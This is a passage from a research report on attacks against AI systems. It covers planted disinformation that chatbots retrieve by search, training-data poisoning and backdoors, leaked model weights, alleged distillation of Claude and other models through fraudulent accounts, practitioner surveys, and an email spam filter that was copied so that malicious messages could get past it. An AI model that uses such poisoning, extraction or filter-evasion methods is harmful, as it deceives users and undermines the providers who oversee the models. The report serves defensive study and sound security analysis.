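A fair test would be to train two small models on the same data, with the project's text added for one of them, and compare how well they write programs. The text is public, so anyone with a modest computing budget could do this. The test would show how much the text harms a model trained on it, but not how much of the text ends up in training data.

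### False claims that chatbots find by searching

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes more than 3 million articles a year. The sites have few human readers, so the group suggested that the network might be aimed at the crawlers that collect training data.

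In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data on false claims to AI companies, tested whether chatbots would repeat false claims spread by the Pravda network. It put 15 of these claims to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, about a third repeated the claim, and 56 linked to articles on Pravda sites.

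A link suggests that the chatbot found the page through a search while answering. Where an answer repeated a claim without a link, the chatbot might have learned the claim in training or found it on another site that carried the same story. NewsGuard's test therefore shows that the network influenced some answers, but gives little evidence that it had corrupted the models' training.

Later in 2025, Alyukov and co-workers offered a different explanation in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Only 5% of the answers they collected from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. They attributed these references to "data voids", subjects on which reliable outlets have published little. A chatbot that searches for an obscure rumour may find almost nothing except the pages that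 spread it.

The gap between 5% and a third is probably due largely to the questions. NewsGuard chose claims that it knew the network had promoted and worded many of its questions to invite a false answer, so its figure is closer to a worst case. Data voids don't rule out manipulation. An invented story starts with a void because nobody else has written about it, and a large network can fill that void before fact-checkers notice.

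Web search can explain some apparent cases of training data poisoning. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a reporter who published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite Schneier's title, they almost certainly found the page by searching, because a day is far too short for a company to collect a new page, train a model on it and release the result.

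The other case comes from a Reddit community that plants false stories for AI systems to find. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the community had gained 46,000 followers since January. After members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, the AI summaries in the DuckDuckGo search engine repeated the claim for a time. The posts also claimed that he had caught rabies from a bite by the vice president, and that the vice president had died aged 205.

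AdNews attributes the error to the language model's training on the posts, but a search feature that summarises recent pages would make the same mistake without retraining. The false answer later disappeared, which fits search better than training. A researcher at Monash University told AdNews that such attacks are "pretty effective" at influencing AI systems, but the article gives no measurements of a model before and after training. Reddit considers the community satire and has taken no action against it.

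### Why there are so few confirmed cases

Poisoning may be rare. Carlini and colleagues' search for malicious images on expired domains found none, although it covered only one kind of attack. An advertiser or propagandist who can change a chatbot's answers within a day by publishing a web page also has little reason to wait months for a training run that may filter the page out. To test whether poisoning is rare, developers could search their training data for known poison, such as Nightshade's patterns or Poison Fountain's text, and publish what they find.

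Poisoning may also be common but ineffective. Researchers could check this by publishing harmless invented facts on ordinary websites and recording when each one appeared. With search turned off, they would later put the same questions about these facts to new models and to models trained before the facts existed. If the new models answered no better than the old ones, the pages had probably been filtered out or had no measurable effect in training. The researchers would have to keep the experiment secret until then. The hot-dog ranking is no longer suitable because so many articles have described it as a hoax.

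Protest poisoning has no confirmed successes, most likely because it doesn't work. Groups such as Poison Fountain want to cause visible damage, so if they had ruined a model, they would probably have announced it. Someone who plants a backdoor may keep quiet about it, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of how many backdoors exist.

Scanning finished models could provide better evidence, but it would take many scans. Suppose 5% of models contained a backdoor and a scanner found 60% of those. Each scan would then have a 3% chance of finding one, and the chance of finding none in 50 independently trained models would be

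(1 − 0.03)⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

Fifty clean results would therefore be weak evidence against a rate of 5%. At that rate, it would take 99 scans for the chance of all of them coming back clean to fall below 5%. This calculation also assumes that the scanner detects real attackers' backdoors as well as it detects the ones researchers planted to test it, which nobody can check without a confirmed case.

Finally, companies may know of cases they haven't disclosed. ByteDance dismissed its intern about two months before the story spread online, and Google disclosed the attacks on its spam filter without saying how they ended. Admitting that someone had poisoned a model would worry customers and could help other attackers. An outside body could collect reports in confidence and publish only the totals. If companies that had never announced a case then reported several, secrecy would explain part of the shortage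 of reported cases. If they reported none, secrecy would be a less likely explanation, but the companies could still have missed attacks. The ByteDance team spent months looking for the cause of visible training failures, and a careful attacker would try to avoid causing such failures.

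## Reported cases of model theft and the dispute over distillation

When stolen weights appear online, anyone can download and run them, so there is little doubt of the theft. This has happened to at least three well-known developers. It is much harder for outsiders to prove that one model was trained on another's answers, because the evidence is in the accuser's query records and the accused's training data.

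### Leaked weights

NovelAI, a US company that sells AI writing and drawing tools, launched an anime image generator in October 2022. Within days, an intruder broke into its code repositories and copied its source code and models, which then spread through file-sharing networks. NovelAI had built the generator by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, so it mainly lost the results of its own training on anime pictures. Hobbyists ran the leaked model at home without a subscription. They also averaged its weights with those of other models, and the resulting models became popular.

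Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, in February 2023. It sent the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but programmers were soon running the smallest model on laptops. The leak cost Meta little revenue, since it didn't sell the model, but Meta could no longer control who used it. That July, Meta let almost anyone download LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, and use it commercially.

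In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral sold through its API. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model, which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. The leaked file was a compressed version with less precise weights. Mensch said it also carried a watermark, but he didn't say whether the watermark had identified the customer. Mistral didn't insist that the file be removed.

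Only NovelAI's leak involved a break-in. The LLaMA and Mistral files came from people who had received them legitimately, so stronger security on the developers' servers would not have prevented those leaks. No comparable leak from a leading developer seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026. But the earlier cases became known because the leakers published the files, and a competitor or government that stole weights for its own use would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

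### The designs taken from Google

The best-documented insider case involved confidential documents, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of them to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During this period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began to set up another. He told possible investors that he could adapt Google's technology to build an AI supercomputer. In December 2023, shortly before resigning, he downloaded the documents to his own computer.

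The documents described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Someone with a model's weights can run it on rented hardware the same day, but using chip designs requires getting the chips manufactured, building a data centre and then training a model. The case is therefore evidence that an insider could take AI secrets from a large company for almost a year, but not that anyone has taken the weights of a Google model.

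Prosecutors sorted the documents into seven categories of trade secret and charged Ding with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each category. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The Justice Department had presented Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai as evidence of his intentions. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding had never used, transferred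 or tried to sell the documents.

The seven theft convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

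In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions don't require proof to a jury, which makes them attractive when prosecutors can't show a connection to a foreign state.

### The accusations up to April 2026

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it did not publish the evidence. OpenAI repeated the accusation in February 2026, according to The Next Web. The same month, Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, but did not say who was responsible.

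In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid the alleged use.

| Company | Exchanges | What the queries were for, according to Anthropic |
|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers, and rewording replies on politically sensitive subjects |
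| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and work as an agent |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding as an agent and using software tools |

The total averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across accounts. The resellers that supplied the accounts also mixed these queries with unrelated customers' requests. In Liu, Guo and Dong's experiments, such mixing made extraction much harder to detect.

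Some of the alleged queries, from DeepSeek's accounts, had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model in training then never imitates Claude's text, so provenance marks in that text would not carry over to it.

Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, and in some cases on what other companies had seen. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

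On 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. It promised to share information with US companies, help them coordinate and develop good practices, and consider ways to hold the copiers accountable. The office conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (memorandum quoted in Defense One, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The next day, the US State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

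### The September advisory

The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

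The alleged methods include buying access from resellers, sharing premium subscriptions among teams and spreading requests over many accounts and cloud services. The agencies also list models they believe benefited. For example, they say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and that StepFun used Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4's coding skills.

More broadly, the advisory claims that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies infer the government's awareness and present no direct evidence that it organised the campaigns.

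The agencies make three recommendations to US companies:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance.
2. Subtly alter the answers to suspected copiers so that they are less useful for training.
3. Share intelligence with other model developers, cloud providers and resellers, because each sees only part of a campaign.

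SecureWorld lists shallower reasoning, different but correct chains of reasoning, and changes of style as ways to alter the answers. The agencies advise companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the change, but not to tell suspected copiers, who would then look for another way in.

The evidence that this works is weak. In the experiments described earlier, alterations strong enough to do lasting damage to a surrogate also ruined the answers for customers, and paraphrasing barely affected copying. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect to spot such countermeasures.

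Honest customers are also likely to receive altered answers. If a provider has 100,000 customers, 100 of whom are copiers, and its detector flags 90% of copiers and 1% of everyone else, it will flag 90 copiers and 999 honest customers. More than nine in ten of the customers who get worse answers will therefore be honest. They will have paid full price and won't know to complain. A researcher who tests the model through an ordinary account could publish results that are too low. Providers could limit the harm by having a person review each flagged account before altering its answers, though that is slower.

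### Models that did not exist yet

The advisory lists models that the agencies say DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but most of them came out after V3 first appeared in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek kept the same names for several updated versions, which could explain the discrepancy. For seven of the listed models, the table shows the next version of V3 or R1 that DeepSeek released.

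| Model on the list | Released | Next version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

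An experimental version of V3.2 came out on the same day as Claude Sonnet 4.5, too early to have been trained on its answers. The six days between Claude Sonnet 4 and R1-0528 also left little time to collect answers and train on them, but V3.1 followed in August. Later versions can therefore account for every model in the table.

They can't account for the dates the agencies give. The advisory puts DeepSeek's copying from these models "between late 2024 and mid-2025", when Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 weren't available to the public. The most likely explanation is careless drafting, perhaps because somebody merged several campaigns into one list and kept the dates of the first. The error doesn't show that the copying never happened, but it makes the advisory's other details harder to rely on, and the advisory is the most detailed public evidence available.

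It also matters which version of R1 the accusation concerns. The original made DeepSeek famous, and the agencies describe R1 as "released in early 2025". Of the models on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and probably the smaller GPT-4o mini were available before then, and none was a reasoning model. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out four months before R1 and would have been the obvious one to copy, but it isn't on the list. The advisory therefore supports the claim that DeepSeek used American models to improve R1 much more strongly than the claim that it used them to create R1.

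Moonshot's list has different problems. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without opening an account or hiding its identity. No later version explains why the model belongs in a list of unauthorised extraction. The list also includes GPT-3, although the agencies date Moonshot's campaign from mid-2025 and OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 models by early 2024. "GPT-3" may be loose shorthand for GPT-3.5.

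The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of copied data. DeepSeek based the figure on 2.788 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour, and stated in its technical report that it covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, including those on data. Many news reports ignored that caveat. Buying the answers would hardly have changed the total. Zhang and colleagues paid $173 for 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini, so 150,000 queries would cost about $2,600 at that price, and about $130,000 even if Claude cost 50 times as much. The agencies' complaint makes more sense if it refers to the research that American companies had paid for.

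### What the accusers can and can't show

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and used its February statement to argue for them, saying that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models and so doesn't show that the restrictions have failed. These interests don't make the accusation false, but outsiders can't check it because neither Anthropic nor the government has published the underlying logs.

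The accusations support one another less than their number suggests because their sources are only partly independent. SecureWorld notes that the advisory relies on companies' disclosures to describe the account networks, and the advisory repeats details from Anthropic's statement, such as MiniMax's switch to a new model within 24 hours. The agencies may have secret intelligence of their own, but the public document doesn't show how much.

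The claim that employees of these companies sent the queries is better supported than the claim that the answers were used for training. Anthropic says it traced accounts to individuals, and it would be embarrassed if a named company could prove this wrong. But programmers in China also use Claude for everyday work, and the agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to develop its own software. Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated such use from the 13 million exchanges. False locations and borrowed accounts are weak evidence of training, because anyone in China who wants to use Claude needs them. Thousands of nearly identical prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning are much stronger evidence.

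Tests of the finished models don't settle whether one was distilled from another. DeepSeek's V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT when it first came out, which could result from distillation or from training on web pages containing ChatGPT's answers. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, a test meant to identify copied models did worse than guessing.

Anthropic could let an independent examiner see the logs without publishing customers' data. The accused companies could let the examiner search their training data for the answers Anthropic says it sent. A match on thousands of long answers would be close to proof that a company had trained on them. If the answers weren't there, Anthropic would have to explain what the queries were for. Their absence wouldn't be conclusive, however, because a company could hand over an incomplete dataset.

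### How much copying contributed

No good independent estimate exists of how much distillation improved the Chinese models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular company. The later September advisory describes distillation as core, but infers this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A company might run such campaigns even for a modest improvement if the answers are cheap.

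A rough calculation shows where copied answers could matter. If an exchange with Claude produced 1,000 tokens on average, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to

150,000 × 1,000 = 150 million tokens

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so this is about 0.001% of the total. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be about 0.09% of a dataset that size. Even if the exchanges were ten times as long, they could supply only a tiny part of what a model learns in pretraining.

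Later stages of training need far less data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in the main round of fine-tuning for R1, and 150,000 well-chosen answers would be a large addition to a set that size. The number of tokens is therefore a poor guide to the effect on the finished model. Anthropic also counted only the exchanges it detected with its own models.

The development of R1 is some evidence that copying was not decisive. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked solutions. Its score on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. Other researchers have since used similar methods successfully on smaller open models. When *Nature* published the R1 study in September 2025, DeepSeek stated that it had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages in V3's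 training data contained answers generated by those models. This is the company's own account, and it covers the original R1, not the later versions or the other five companies.

A better estimate would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the copied answers and one without. Only the accused companies can run that test on their own models. Outside researchers could approximate it by adding 150,000 answers from a stronger model to the fine-tuning data for one version of an openly documented model, then measuring how much extra reinforcement learning a version without those answers needs to match it. The result would be in computing time, which export controls are also meant to restrict.

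### Who has the better argument

The American companies are mainly concerned with who pays for research. A developer spends money on ideas that fail, on people who write and mark answers, and on months of computing. A competitor can obtain the most useful results for the price of a subscription. If this becomes normal, companies will have less reason to pay for research, or will sell access to fewer people. The US government adds that copying helps Chinese companies get around the limits on advanced chips. Anthropic also warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so they could help people develop weapons or attack computer networks.

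These arguments don't depend on distillation being central to Chinese AI development. Even a modest benefit could be unfair if a company obtained it through false accounts after agreeing not to train competing models. The argument about safeguards is less clear, because a model's response to dangerous requests depends mostly on the further training its own developer gives it, and a developer can add or omit safeguards whether or not it copied another model.

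The American side accepts that distillation is a standard technique, and a defence of the Chinese companies can start there. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate" when a developer applies it to its own models, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that companies and open-source groups also distil other people's systems in legitimate work. Several of the accused companies publish their weights and methods, which American companies then use. The strongest version of the Chinese position is that everyone in the field learns from everyone else, and that the United States objects only now that a rival is catching up.

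This defence is weakest on the question of permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Training on the answers of an openly released model, or of one's own model, is different from using a false name to train on a model's answers after its provider has forbidden it. But if permission is what matters, the American laboratories are open to the same charge. Artists, authors and news organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without consent, as CyberScoop points out. Lichtenberg (2026) places Anthropic's accusation in this longer debate about the line between standard practice and fraud.

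The companies reply that training on a book is fair use, a US copyright exception that allows certain uses without permission. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup accepted this argument for books that Anthropic bought, but not for the millions of pirated copies it kept in a library. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books. A few months before Alsup's ruling, another federal judge rejected fair use for Ross, a company that trained a legal search engine on material from its competitor Westlaw. One important difference was that Ross was building a direct substitute for Westlaw.

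A chatbot trained on Claude's answers competes with Claude more directly than a chatbot trained on novels competes with those novels. This difference favours the laboratories, but it helps them less against news organisations, whose readers can get a summary from a chatbot instead of visiting the site. Many of those sites also had terms that forbade automated collection, so a laboratory that wants courts to enforce its own terms strictly will find it hard to argue that it was free to ignore other people's terms.

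### What the law forbids

No US law specifically bans distillation. Whether a particular case is illegal depends on how the copier got the original model's answers and what terms it had agreed to.

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unreleased weights should qualify, as Google's chip designs did in Ding's case. Answers that a provider sends to any paying customer are harder to call secret, and the federal statute expressly allows reverse engineering. The provider's best argument is that the copier used "improper means", which include misrepresentation. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a program had collected some 43 million insurance quotes from a website where the public could look up single quotes for free. A federal appeals court held that the availability of each quote didn't settle whether taking so many was theft of the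 underlying database. A laboratory could argue that its model resembles the database, although a surrogate only approximates the model.

Contract law offers the simplest claim. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using the models' answers to build competing models, and anyone who creates an account accepts those terms. The provider still has to identify the customer behind a reseller, prove a loss and collect damages, possibly in China. The terms also don't bind a developer who finds the answers on a public website and never had an account. In 2024, a US court dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that had collected public posts, partly because contract terms can't create a private version of copyright. A judge might treat terms about model answers the same way.

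The US law against computer misuse covers access without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, in a case about a police officer who had looked up a number plate for money. It ruled that someone who is allowed to use a database doesn't break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. By that reasoning, a customer with a valid account who trains a model on the provider's answers probably commits no computer crime. A company that returns under false names after the provider has banned it is in a weaker position.

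Copyright may give the laboratories the least protection. US copyright law requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office has said that a prompt alone generally doesn't make a person the author of what a model writes. OpenAI's terms also assign its rights in the answers to the customer. Whether weights have a human author is unsettled, since an automatic process calculates them from data. That question hardly matters for distillation, because the copier trains new weights without ever having the original ones.

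Congress has considered a different approach in the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in April 2026. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that had extracted US models and the networks that supplied their accounts. The government would publish a list and report on how much each company relied on distillation. It could then restrict exports to those companies or block their property. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, but it still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

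Just Security supports the bill partly because its public findings would replace the accusers' own disclosures as the basis for debate. It also warns that cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to listed companies, and that American firms that have built products on Chinese open models might not know whether they could keep using them. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the US think tank IAPS, recommends that the government go further and address the connection between distillation and access to advanced chips.

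The agencies' third recommendation, sharing intelligence, has its own legal obstacle. US competition law makes companies cautious about exchanging information with rivals, and an April Bloomberg report cited by Just Security said that uncertainty about what the law allows had limited their cooperation on distillation. In 2014, US competition authorities announced that properly designed sharing of cyberattack information was unlikely to break the law. The Just Security article asks them for a similar statement on distillation, which would let a provider warn competitors about a network of false accounts without first asking its lawyers about each message.

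## Surveys, incident records and expert assessments

Companies rarely disclose attacks on their own models, so researchers have asked the people who build and protect those models which attacks they worry about and which they have encountered. Other groups keep public records of incidents, and security experts have estimated how easily someone could steal a leading model's weights.

### The attacks practitioners fear

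Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. They asked each organisation which attack from a list would harm it most.

| Attack | Times named |
|---|---:|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Reconstructing training data from the model | 4 |
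| Membership inference | 3 |
| Inputs altered to fool a finished model | 2 |

The published figures add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could pick only one attack. Kumar and colleagues suspected that Tay, which one financial company mentioned by name, was part of the reason poisoning ranked first.

The question concerned how much damage an attack would do rather than how likely it was. One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning seemed "futuristic" compared with targeted phishing and malware. Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of such attacks, and only three of the 25 that gave a clear answer said they secured their machine learning systems. The sample had no startups, and ten of the organisations were in cybersecurity, so awareness outside the sample was probably even lower.

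### The attacks they have met

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Twenty-four (17.3%) said they had encountered a "circumvention" of an AI system. When asked for details, only five described attacks on machine learning: three attempts to fool a finished model and two cases of poisoning. Nobody reported model theft. Of the other 19, nine gave too little information to judge, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency.

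One of the two poisoning reports is vague. In the other, employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, which requires no optimisation or knowledge of the model.

Two cases among 139 respondents is 1.4%. Grosse and colleagues recruited respondents through personal contacts and online communities, and even a random sample of that size would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. A respondent whose model had an undiscovered backdoor would also have answered no. The lack of reported model theft is even weaker evidence, because theft is harder to notice. Some reported attacks may also not have been attacks, since two respondents who reported mistakes by self-driving cars doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

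Respondents who considered poisoning irrelevant most often explained that outsiders couldn't reach their training data.

### How much access outsiders have

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 what third parties could access. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders couldn't access the training data, and 6.6% said it was public.

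Closed data can still be poisoned if some of it comes from public sources, where an attacker could alter it before the company collects it. At least 42% of the respondents with closed data used such sources. Nearly half of all respondents also fine-tuned third-party models, and could inherit a backdoor from them.

Grosse and colleagues then compared these answers with the assumptions in research papers. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of respondents took that proportion of their data from public sources. Most of the others used either no public data or a great deal. This criticism applies less to recent work on language models, where the attacker often poisons well below 1% of the training data.

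On model theft, the survey found that 35.3% of respondents let outsiders both send inputs to a model and see its outputs. The table compares the number of queries they allowed with the number needed for attacks described in 40 papers.

| Queries | Respondents who allowed this many | Papers whose attack needed this many |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
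| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on numbers of queries that few real systems allow. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit. Adding up the table's rows shows that about 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, enough for many of the published attacks.

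These figures measure what practitioners believed outsiders could do, not what a determined intruder could actually do. Grosse and colleagues also excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so their results describe companies that trained or adapted their own models in 2023. They don't cover the many companies that now build products on a hosted language model.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

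Recent academic surveys add little evidence on how often attacks happen. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report* covers businesses' use of AI and their precautions rather than the attacks they have suffered.

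A commercial poll gave a much higher figure. IO, a security and compliance company, surveyed 3,001 security managers in the UK and the United States, and 26% (about 780) said that data poisoning had affected their organisation in the past year, according to IT Brief UK's *One in four UK & US firms hit by AI data poisoning attacks* (2025).

AI use has grown since 2022, but probably not enough to explain a jump from 1.4% to 26%. More likely, many respondents counted any bad data that reached an AI system, including false pages that a chatbot found by searching. In the 2022 survey, only five of 24 reports held up after a request for details. If the same proportion of IO's reports held up, the rate would be about 5%. IO also has a commercial interest in the result.

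Other recent studies show that companies take poisoning seriously, but not that it has happened to them. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what the world's largest companies publish about AI risks, quotes the energy company GE Vernova, which requires suppliers to keep a catalogue of trusted data sources to help guard against poisoning and backdoors. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) classifies security problems that developers reported in AI projects, and 29 of the problems concern data integrity. One developer warned of "possible tampering" if a project ran on untrusted computers, which is a weakness rather than an attack.

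*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting, finds few documented attacks on AI systems in operation, despite the large academic literature on such attacks. It suggests that this is because attackers prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers, which are cheaper and more reliable. The analyst in Kumar and colleagues' study made much the same point six years earlier.

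### What incident records count

The best-known collection of attacks on AI systems is ATLAS, run by MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. It began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, whose organisers asked for attacks on commercial systems in use that the contributor had permission to publish. Contributors could include researchers, so *ATLAS* (2026) labels each case study as either an "incident", meaning a real attack, or an "exercise", meaning a researcher's test.

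Of 13 case studies that MITRE added between December 2025 and March 2026, five are incidents and eight are exercises. Most involve AI agents, and none involves poisoned training data or a stolen model. Three have the word "poisoned" in their titles, but in each case the attacker tampered with an add-on or tool that an agent uses. A keyword count would wrongly include these three as training data poisoning.

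The older case studies that deal most directly with poisoned training data and copied models are these:

| Case | Label | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | Incident | Users sent abuse to Microsoft's chatbot |
| VirusTotal | Incident | Someone uploaded many mutated copies of a ransomware program to a service that supplies samples to antivirus companies |
| Split-view poisoning | Exercise | Carlini and colleagues showed that expired domains could poison image datasets |
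| Translation services | Exercise | Researchers trained copies of commercial translation systems on their answers |
| GPT-2 | Exercise | Researchers rebuilt a model that OpenAI had withheld, using its published description |
| Proofpoint | Exercise | Researchers copied part of an email filter |

That makes two real attacks and one exercise for poisoning, and three exercises but no real attacks for model theft. Even these small counts include questionable cases. It is unclear whether Tay learned from the abuse, and there is no public evidence that the VirusTotal uploads changed any company's model. Rebuilding GPT-2 was not model theft by this report's definition, because the researchers used neither its weights nor its answers.

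The lack of real thefts in MITRE's case studies reflects what people submit, since model weights from NovelAI, Meta and Mistral certainly leaked. A company has little reason to submit a case study about a theft that the public doesn't know about.

The AI Incident Database, which volunteers help to compile, is much larger and covers alleged harms of every kind, whether or not anyone attacked the system. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). One event can generate many reports, so the number of reports partly reflects press attention. Contributors also fill in the optional fields inconsistently, so the database cannot provide a reliable count of poisoning or theft.

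*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a standard form for reporting incidents, which would record who had access to the data and model, which security measures the attacker got around, and how the incident affected confidentiality, integrity and availability. Researchers could then count attacks by type, but only those that someone had noticed and reported.

### The copied email filter

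In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security found that Proofpoint's email filtering software wrote its spam scores into the headers of each message. At some companies, an outsider could collect these scores by writing to addresses that didn't exist, because a mail server behind the filter returned the messages with the scores still attached.

The researchers trained a copy of the scoring model on the messages and their scores. They studied the copy to find which words improved a score, then used those words to write malicious emails that the real system would rate more favourably. CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, lists the weakness, although it rarely lists model copying.

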